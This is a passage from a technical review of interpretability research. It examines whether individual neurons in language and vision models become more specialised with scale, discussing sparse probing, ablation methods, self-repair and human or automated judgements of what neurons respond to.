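For each feature and layer, they used adaptive thresholding to go from k = 256 down to 1. They then took the best layer in each model and averaged over the features in a category.

On average, representations became sparser as the models grew. The change was visible for programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some of the simplest plain-text features were sparsest in the smallest models. Among individual features, some had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size, some appeared to split into finer features, and many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern.

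Gurnee and colleagues explain this with a combination of the quantization model and neuron splitting. The explanation is plausible, but the quantization model predicts more sparsity for rarer features as models grow and splitting predicts less, so together they can fit almost any trend in a single feature. Testing the explanation properly would require predicting beforehand which features will split.

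The plain-text result may also arise because whether a token contains a capital letter is a fixed property of the token, so the embedding (the model's initial vector for the token) can already encode it. The network then has little need for a neuron that detects it. Gurnee and colleagues give this reason for not finding sparse representations of prefixes and suffixes.

Differences between the datasets may account for more of the pattern. For human languages, programming languages and document sources, the probes used activations averaged over a whole passage. A neuron that fires only on French nouns will fire somewhere in almost every French passage, so its average can identify French perfectly. For parts of speech and plain-text properties, the probes used single tokens, where a neuron that narrow has lower recall. If neurons do become narrower as models grow, the change would not show up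 in the passage-level datasets but would look like a loss of sparsity in the token-level ones. This could explain part of the contrast between programming languages and plain-text properties, but not the result for facts about people, where the probes used only surname tokens.

The models also all came from one family, an early version of Pythia that EleutherAI has since updated, and were trained on one collection of text. Larger models have more neurons to choose from, so their best neuron will tend to score higher by chance alone, as a later section explains.

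These results need not contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that neurons in larger Pythia models are less selective, because that finding is about the typical neuron rather than the best one for each feature.

### Labels that suit one model size better than another

Neuron splitting can make a more specialised model look less sparse, as in the all-capitals example from the first section. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens in capitals, of which 50 are abbreviations, 30 are constants in Python code and 20 are people shouting. A small model has one all-capitals neuron, which fires on 90% of each group and on 10 other tokens. A large model has three neurons, each of which fires on exactly one group. The table shows the best F1 for each model.

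| Label and number of neurons | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals, k = 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All capitals, k = 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| All capitals, k = 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Abbreviations only, k = 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With the coarse label, the large model's best single neuron has perfect precision but finds only half of the tokens, so the large model does better than the small one only when the probe can use all three neurons. With the finer label, the large model does better even at k = 1, because half of the tokens on which the small model's neuron fires are now mistakes or belong to the other groups. Whether single neurons appear to get worse or better with size in these two networks therefore depends on which labels a study uses.

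No single level of detail is right in general. Dravid and colleagues note that a unit responding to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is mammals but polysemantic if it is species. The most suitable level may also change with model size, so a fixed dataset may match the features of a 70-million-parameter model but be too coarse for one a hundred times larger. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the reuse of datasets across model sizes.

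Reporting precision and recall separately would help, because when a feature splits, single neurons should show high precision but falling recall. Researchers could also label the same text at several levels of detail. Gurnee and colleagues suggest training a probe to predict a coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few finer ones, a test that relies less on human categories.

### Why a feature may need several neurons

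If one neuron detects a feature poorly and five detect it well, superposition is only one possible reason. The feature may also be a union of finer ones, as with capitals, or a composition of several broader ones. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a network might detect athletes with several polysemantic neurons that all respond to them, or with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. To recognise a living female footballer, it might instead combine neurons for "living", "female" and "football".

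One can often recognise a union by checking which neurons fire together, because each athlete should activate only the neuron for their own sport. In both composition and superposition the neurons fire together, so telling those two apart requires looking at how the neurons behave on other text. A neuron for "female" should fire on women in general, whereas a neuron in superposition should fire on unrelated things.

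Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete. On a wider range of text, most of them fired on anything related to the sport, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Another feature, whether a statement is false, had no sparse representation. Probes for it kept improving until they used about 1,000 neurons, when accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that these probes detected a general reaction to unexpected text rather than falsehood.

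### Negative examples that are too easy

A high score at k = 1 can be misleading too, because it depends on which examples the probe has to reject. If a probe for politicians uses their names as positive examples, a neuron that responds to people in general would score well when the negative examples are random tokens, and a neuron that responds to anything political would score well when they are other people's names.

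For the compound-word experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took 21 phrases such as "social security". For each one, they collected 2,000 passages that end with the phrase and 8,000 that end with only one of its two words in the right place. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On ordinary text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases that weren't in the dataset. Polysemantic neurons can solve this task in all of the models, so we can learn little about specialisation from the finding that compound words are about equally sparse at every model size.

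Rare negative examples cause the same trouble even when they are in the dataset. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which make up so little of the non-title text that they barely affected the score.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the phrase experiment on newer models with 1,500 two-word phrases. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the first six layers, single-neuron probes averaged between 0.85 and 0.89 in Gemma 3 4B and about 0.95 in Qwen 3 4B. They then checked whether each chosen neuron's most strongly activating text contained the phrase. It did for none of the phrases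 in Gemma and for 0.6% of them in Qwen. This test is strict because a neuron could fail it by responding reliably to a phrase but more strongly to something else, though such a neuron would still not be specialised for the phrase.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a larger model, did much better on this test. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for any given token. The match rate among neurons in these small MLPs was 20.1%. Each layer has about 90,000 such neurons, compared with about 10,000 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. This fits the idea that extra neurons go to narrow features, but the two models also differ in architecture and generation, so the number of neurons may not explain the higher match rate.

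### How well a probe does without specialised neurons

A high probe score is evidence about individual neurons only if arbitrary combinations of neurons score lower. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in four early layers of Pythia 1B by a random matrix, which made each new coordinate a random mixture of all the neurons. They trained one-coordinate probes for compound words on both versions and compared the 50 best coordinates in each. The original neurons scored higher than the random mixtures, and usually one to five of them stood out from the rest. The neurons are therefore a meaningful basis, at least for this task and model size. When comparing model sizes, they also calculated how much better a probe on k neurons does than a classifier on k random mixtures. This comparison is more informative than the raw F1 score, because random mixtures might also become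 more useful in larger layers.

The advantage of choosing neurons carefully shrinks as the number of neurons, k, grows. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), another study of hallucination, compared its selected neurons with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The selected neurons beat the random average for sets of up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model, and were slightly better for sets of up to 128 in a Llama model. At large k, the F1 score therefore mostly reflects information spread throughout the network.

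Untrained networks are a stricter test because they can't have learned any features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of sparse probes on MLP neurons in a middle layer of two models, before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones.

| Model | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
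|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.039 |

The larger model scores 0.049 higher when trained, but it also scores 0.039 higher when untrained, so about four fifths of its apparent advantage doesn't depend on anything the models learned. The untrained scores are probably high because random neurons still respond differently to different tokens, and many labels are easy to guess from the words in a text. The two models also have different tokenizers, so width may not explain the rise in the untrained score. The difference between trained and untrained networks is about 0.01 greater for Llama, which is much smaller than the spreads of roughly 0.07 to 0.16 that Ye and colleagues report around the individual scores. Two models can't establish a trend, but these results show that a scaling study needs an untrained baseline at every size.

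### Newer model families

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran sparse probes on 113 tasks, including sentiment, factual recall, code and toxicity. They were comparing neurons with transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP layers, but their results cover several sizes in three model families. They treated each gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which suits gated layers. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the single-neuron score and a perfect AUC of 1 closes when the probe can use 16 units.

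| Model | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 16 | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.049 | 30% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 33% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.045 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.902 | 0.047 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.042 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.906 | 0.045 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.925 | 0.042 | 36% |

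The best single unit is a better detector in the larger models of all three families, in line with the average trend in Pythia. It is much less clear whether features become more concentrated. The gain from using 16 units falls slightly with size, which suggests more concentration, but the share of the gap that they close rises, which suggests less. The main change is that detection improves with size across the whole curve, from one unit to many.

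Even the improvement at k = 1 may come partly from how it was measured. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its score on the test data, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They also didn't include untrained networks, so we don't know how much of the improvement would remain after subtracting the scores of untrained networks.

### Neurons that encode a feature without being used for it

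A probe can detect information that the network itself never uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this in multilingual BERT with grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They studied the 768 coordinates of the model's word representations rather than MLP neurons, but the argument applies to both.

They first showed that a good probe can hide a bad choice of coordinates. In about half of the 156 cases they examined, one type of probe did better with random or deliberately bad coordinates than another type did with the coordinates it ranked highest. Gurnee and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the same kind of final classifier, whichever method selected the coordinates.

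The coordinates that best reveal a property are not always the ones the model relies on. Antverg and Belinkov tested which coordinates a model uses by shifting them from their average for one grammatical value towards their average for another. A successful shift turns "makes" into "made" without turning it into a different verb. For English tense in an early layer, shifting 30 coordinates chosen by mean difference succeeded for 38% of predictions. A more elaborate method, which generally chose the best small sets for probing, reached only 26% with 150 coordinates.

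Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap in sparse autoencoders. Changing the unit most closely associated with one concept often affected several others, even though the units had looked well separated when the researchers measured only what each unit predicts.

The same doubt applies to one of the clearest scaling results in Pythia. Facts about people became more sparsely represented as the models grew. But when Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons for these facts, the models' ability to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they are alive hardly changed. Earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so that these neurons only respond to it, or other neurons may do the same job. By contrast, switching off a neuron for French made the models worse at predicting French text.

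## Ablation: what a model loses when a neuron is removed

Ablating a neuron means switching it off and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text. This shows whether the model uses the neuron, whereas activations and probes only show what the neuron responds to. But the damage also depends on how many other neurons do similar work, and larger models have far more neurons. If removing a neuron does little harm in a large model, the neuron may be less specialised, or more of the other neurons may do similar work.

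### Ablation specificity

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by Δ_on on text from the neuron's target domain, such as French, and by Δ_off on other text. Ablation specificity is how much more the removal raises the loss on the target domain, measured as either the difference Δ_on − Δ_off or the ratio Δ_on / Δ_off.

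Removing one neuron might raise the loss by 0.10 on French and 0.01 elsewhere, while removing another raises it by 0.010 and 0.001. The ratio is 10 for both neurons, but the difference is 0.09 for the first and 0.009 for the second. The difference therefore depends on how much the model relies on the neuron as well as how specific the neuron is to French. The ratio avoids this problem, but it is unstable when the increase elsewhere is close to zero. If the second neuron's increase elsewhere were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, its ratio would be 20.

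Removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so researchers need to compare the neuron with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. They need many of these, because a few neurons have far more influence than the rest. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) measured how much each neuron in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M affects the prediction of rare words. About 1.7% of the neurons had a consistently high influence, and 87.4% contributed almost nothing. A control group of ten random neurons from that layer would contain none of the influential ones 84% of the time. The influential neurons are not necessarily specialised in rare words, because they may affect common words just as much.

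### Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean

The usual ways to remove a neuron are to set its activation to zero or to fix it at its average over some reference text. Suppose French makes up 10% of the reference text, and two neurons each have one activation value on French and another on everything else. The table shows how much each method changes these values.

| Activation on French / other text | Change when set to zero | Change when set to mean |
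|---|---|---|
| 2.0 / 0.0 | −2.0 / 0.0 | −1.8 / +0.2 |
| 1.2 / 1.0 | −1.2 / −1.0 | −0.18 / +0.02 |

Setting the second neuron to zero mostly removes a constant output that the rest of the network has adapted to, so the damage is likely to appear across all text even though the neuron responds differently to French. Setting it to its mean over the reference text keeps the constant part. But mean ablation moves both neurons nine times as far on French as on other text, because the reference text contains nine times as much other text as French. If half of it were French, the two shifts would be equal. A study that uses mean ablation should therefore use the same reference text for every model size.

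In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They also tried resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on unrelated text. Just before the final output, a transformer normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so normalisation amplifies what remains and hides part of the damage. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M mattered most, this amplification occurred every time with zero ablation, 99% of the time with mean ablation and 91% with resampling. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation fixed.

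*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these methods on one scale, using pairs of statements, one true and one false. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. For example, three neurons might all have an activation of 3 on the true statement, but −3, 0 and 1 on the false one. Setting them to zero while the model reads the true statement gives doses of 0, −1 and −2, so the same procedure erases the signal in the first neuron, reverses it in the second and pushes the third past its value for the false statement. If typical activation levels change with model size, zero ablation will be a stronger intervention at some sizes than at others.

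### The French neuron in Pythia

The best-known ablation result on model size comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They used sparse probes to find neurons for French, Go code and US patents, then set each one to zero on every token. The loss rose clearly in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in the others. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

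Wang and colleagues read this as tentative support for their view that monosemanticity declines as models grow.

The effect fell about 40-fold, but the number of neurons grew about 43-fold, from roughly 12,000 to 524,000. The harm was therefore about the same relative to the share of neurons removed. If the small model had 10 equally important French neurons and the large one had 430, each would matter 43 times less in the large model, even if all of them responded only to French. The two factors may match less closely than this, because 0.2% is a rounded figure and the true fall could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 57-fold.

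These figures give only the harm on French, so they can't distinguish less specialisation from more sharing. Comparing specificity would also require the harm on other text at both sizes. The neuron that best detects French may not be the one the model relies on most, and the gap between the two may differ between models.

### Switching off language neurons in groups

Tang and colleagues selected 1% of the neurons in each model by the entropy of their firing rates across languages, then removed them in groups by setting all the neurons for one language at a time to zero. They measured the change in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language.

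When Tang and colleagues removed one language's neurons from LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose mainly in that language. The same pattern appeared in the 13B and 70B versions and in four other model families. The result was less clean when they selected neurons by average activation instead of firing rate. For example, removing Indonesian neurons also affected perplexity in Spanish. These perplexity patterns are the basis for their claim that neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language.

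They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table below shows how much quality fell after each removal, calculated from these scores.

| Neurons removed | Fall in that language | Average fall in the other five | Ratio | Largest fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 3.8 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
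| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.62 (French) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 1.09 (Chinese) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 1.02 (Spanish) |

On average, removing a language's neurons harmed that language most, but it also did considerable harm to others. Removing the Spanish, Japanese or Vietnamese neurons lowered some other language's score by more than the target's. Part of this is a floor effect, since Japanese answers started at 2.86 and had little room to fall. Relative to the starting scores, only removing the Vietnamese neurons still harmed another language more than the target. Removing random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.26, with an average close to zero, so noise doesn't explain the damage to other languages. These results fit poorly with the idea that neurons in the largest model mostly serve one language,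 but showing a trend across model sizes would require the same scores for the 7B and 13B models.

Random neurons may also be a weak control. The selected neurons are concentrated in the first two layers and near the output, and each is active on more than half of the tokens in some language. Random neurons drawn from the whole model would mostly be in the middle layers, and setting any that are rarely active to zero would change little. A stricter control would use random neurons with the same layers and firing rates as the selected ones.

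With its neurons for Simplified Chinese switched off, LLaMA-2 70B gave one answer in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. It had lost much of its ability to write the simplified script, but not Chinese as a whole. This supports the earlier argument that many language neurons track script.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applies the same deactivation to 11 programming languages and English, removing an equal number of neurons for each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing more neurons usually widened the gap between the harm to the target language and the harm to the others. The gap stayed small for C# and Java, which the model represents in much the same way as several other programming languages.

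In CodeLlama 7B, removing the neurons for a programming language had little effect specific to that language. Once the researchers removed more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of the total, performance sometimes fell more on other languages than on the target. Only the English neurons were clearly specific. The researchers suspect the cause is CodeLlama's training, which continued from LLaMA-2 on mostly code. The two models compared are almost the same size, so a difference in ablation specificity between models from different families may not be due to size.

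### Redundancy

Single-neuron ablation can miss neurons that matter a great deal as a group. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical). Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing.

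*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. Masking any one, two or three of four critical neurons did only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Masking neurons together can therefore do far more harm than the sum of the harms from masking each one alone.

Redundancy also limits what we can conclude when an ablation has no effect. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could usually remove about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer without changing the output. Removing 50 coordinates chosen for Spanish gender never changed the gender of the predicted word. Shifting the same coordinates towards their values for the other gender changed it for 37% of words, so ablation had missed coordinates to which the model was sensitive.

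### Self-repair

In self-repair, other parts of the network change their output after a removal, which offsets some of the damage. Redundancy needs no such change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so randomly disabling units during training can't be the only cause.

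Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit (score) of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network made up more than the head had directly contributed.

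Much of this compensation may already be present in the intact model, in which case no backup has to switch on. An upstream component might add 1 to a token's score while a later neuron, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the upstream component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave this way. Ahmad and colleagues found the same relationship in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 neurons and other directions they tested downstream of the main ones, 52 counteracted the signal in proportion to its strength, and this effect shrank when the signal did.

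The best evidence suggests that larger models repair themselves less well, which counts against self-repair as the reason removing the French neuron did so little in Pythia 6.9B. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". In each model, they removed enough of the attention heads that retrieve the name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct support for "Mary" over "John". The table shows how much of this loss reached the output.

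| Pythia model | Direct support removed | Fall at the output | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss and ended slightly more confident than before, while the two largest recovered only a third. This is partly because attention heads that suppress the answer have a larger effect in small models. These heads reduced the margin for "Mary" by about 25% of its final value in the 410M model but only 5% in the 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression to remove.

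If self-repair is also weaker for MLP neurons in larger models, ablating those neurons should do more harm. Self-repair would then be a poor explanation for the small effect of ablating the French neuron, and the remaining explanations would be more sharing or less specialisation. However, the study covers only attention heads on one narrow task, and its smallest model is six times the size of the 70M model in the French comparison.

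Gupta and colleagues' results also include some evidence on sharing. Using the same threshold at every size, they counted 98 retrieval heads in the 410M model (26% of all attention heads) and 389 in the 12B model (27%). The share in the other four models ranged from 21% to 28%. The number of retrieval heads therefore grew roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. Sharing alone could explain the 40-fold fall only if the number of French neurons also grew roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons.

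### Fairer comparisons across model sizes

Researchers could remove the same share of neurons at every model size instead of a single neuron. They could, for example, rank neurons by their specificity to French and remove the top 0.1%, which is 12 neurons in Pythia 70M and 524 in Pythia 6.9B. Tang and colleagues' experiments come close to this design because the neurons for each language other than English make up about a quarter of a percent of the model at all three sizes.

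Removing an equal share of neurons from each model is a fair comparison only if the number of French neurons grows in proportion to model size. Under Dravid and colleagues' model with β = 2, 43 times as many neurons would give only 6.5 times as many isolated features. If all 12 neurons removed from the small model were dedicated to French, the large one would have about 78 such neurons, and the other 446 neurons removed from it would be less specific. Measured specificity would then fall even if every dedicated neuron had become more specific to French.

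An equal-harm design instead removes neurons in ranked order until the total loss has risen by a fixed amount, such as 0.05, and then compares how the harm divides between French and other text. The number of neurons removed also shows how widely the model spreads the work. This design assumes that a rise of 0.05 means the same whether a model's initial loss is high or low. It also assumes that harm builds up gradually, which is not always true, as the four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 show. Gupta and colleagues handled a similar problem by switching off the last head only partly when removing it completely would have overshot their target.

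They also matched the damage before self-repair, measured by the heads' direct contributions to the output, so they could see how repair differed between models. Matching the final loss would hide such differences. But direct contributions are of little use for neurons in early layers, which affect the output mostly through later layers, so studying those neurons may require matching the final loss.

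The simplest option is to compare only the ratio of on-target to off-target harm. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 8% on French and 0.4% elsewhere in a small model, and by 0.2% and 0.01% in a large one, the ratio is 20 in both. The ratio corrects for sharing only if sharing and self-repair reduce both harms by the same factor. Calculating it also requires measuring a change of 0.01% accurately, which takes a lot of text. The ratio also depends on what counts as "elsewhere", because a French neuron will look more specific when the comparison text is computer code than when it is Spanish.

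Plotting both harms against the share of neurons removed would avoid having to choose a single stopping point. Tang and colleagues did something similar for French in LLaMA-2 70B. They selected a growing share of neurons as language-specific, up to 10% for all languages combined, and each time switched off only the French ones. French perplexity rose sharply, while the other languages, except Spanish, were much less affected. Similar curves for the 7B and 13B models, with random neurons from the same layers as a control, would test their claim about larger models much more directly.

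## Judgements by people and AI models of what a neuron responds to

Selectivity scores and probes can only find features that researchers thought to label. Some studies therefore replace the labels with a judge, which can be a person or an AI model. The judge looks at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common. In the stricter versions, the judge must also predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. The judge can describe a neuron at any level of detail, so a neuron for constants in Python code can score as well as a neuron for capital letters in general. But the score depends partly on what the judge can recognise.

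### Quick judgements of language model neurons

Elhage and colleagues used a simple version without the prediction step. They drew 60 random neurons from each of five language models, the smallest with 1 layer and the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. For each neuron, one of the researchers spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages in which it fired strongly. The researcher, who didn't know which model the neuron came from, marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

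About 35% of the neurons passed at most sizes, and 33% passed in the largest model. If the share is constant, the number of interpretable neurons grows in proportion to the total. But with 60 neurons per model, each share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a change of 10 points. The result also depended on the evaluator. One passed only about 20% of these neurons while the other two passed about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations.

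The researchers also judged neurons in a second set of models, which used SoLU, an activation function designed to concentrate features in single neurons. About 60% of neurons passed in the models with up to 40 layers, but only 42% passed in the 64-layer model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also suggest that something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

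### Predicting which image activates a unit

Vision models allow a stricter test, because people can compare many images at a glance. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

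More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of 767 units. The units came from nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The vision transformer units came from the MLP layers, and the convolutional network units were channels, each of which applies one pattern detector across the whole image.

Accuracy was about 80% in all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model. Units were also no easier to interpret in a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images than in one trained on about 1 million labelled images.

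This is good evidence that scale doesn't automatically make units easier to interpret, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models differ in architecture, and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 100 times in the Pythia studies. The two versions of ResNet-50 also had different training objectives. An average can also hide opposite changes. In the models trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, but this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on less data.

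Participants can also choose correctly by elimination, without understanding what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

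The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Another reasonable correction assumes that participants understand the unit in a share q of trials, and otherwise do as well as in the control experiment, with accuracy b. Their overall accuracy is then q + (1 − q)b, and q comes out at about 57% for both models. A difference of a few points between models can therefore appear, disappear or change sign depending on how researchers handle the baseline.

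### Replacing the participants with a program

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like the strongly activating examples. Its average scores for the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human scores. The researchers then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models.

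Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, and the averages differed mainly because some models had more nearly uninterpretable units.

Units in relatively wide convolutional and linear layers scored higher, as one would expect if extra neurons reduce superposition. But scores also rose with depth through most of the network, and later layers in convolutional networks are often wider, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

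*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a different pattern, in which smaller and less accurate convolutional models usually score lower. Its scores measure how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, not how well someone can predict the unit's response to new images. A unit whose strongest inputs look alike could score well and still be hard to predict if it also responds to many other things.

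### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to test the explanations. GPT-4 receives passages with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation, such as "references to films and entertainment". Then, given only this explanation and some text, it simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. The score is based on the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so a perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

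"Language models can explain neurons in language models" scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Explanation scores fell as the model being explained grew. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the fall as steep in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, suggests that later layers may be harder to explain.

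A low score can come from a bad explanation as well as from a mixed neuron, so lower scores in larger models do not by themselves show that their neurons are less specialised. Suppose activations are simply on or off. If a neuron fires on ten unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, and the explanation names only one of them, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.30. A completely specialised neuron can get the same score if it fires on a single feature, present on 1% of tokens, but the explanation describes a category ten times as broad.

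Bad explanations were common. OpenAI found that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. High scores were not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the most confident 0.6% of the explanations on new text and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. It also found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

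### Later automated descriptions

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict an activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two tests that take less. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

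Much of this later work describes sparse autoencoder directions, not neurons, so it provides less evidence about whether neurons become more specialised. Exceptions include a study in the next section that uses GPT-5.4 to judge neurons in vision models. Some newer methods also describe how a unit affects the model's output, because two neurons that respond to the same text can have different effects.

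*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the tendency of short explanations to become vague when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Its system splits a first draft into separate components, groups them by meaning, and revises each description by checking it against the neuron's activations. This should produce better descriptions of polysemantic neurons, but it changes what a high score means. A neuron that responds to both French and football would probably score badly with one short description but could score very well with two good ones, so a study of specialisation would have to count the descriptions as well as score them.

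Automated scores can rise with model size even when the models have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Fuzzing scores increased with size for both the trained and random versions, and were often similar between the two, especially in the larger models.

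Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the autoencoders explains the increase. Each autoencoder had 64 directions per dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. With more directions, each one can cover a narrower set of inputs, which makes the test easier. The study doesn't show that neuron scores behave the same way, but its result is a reason to use untrained baselines for them too, as with sparse probes.

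### What the strongest inputs leave out

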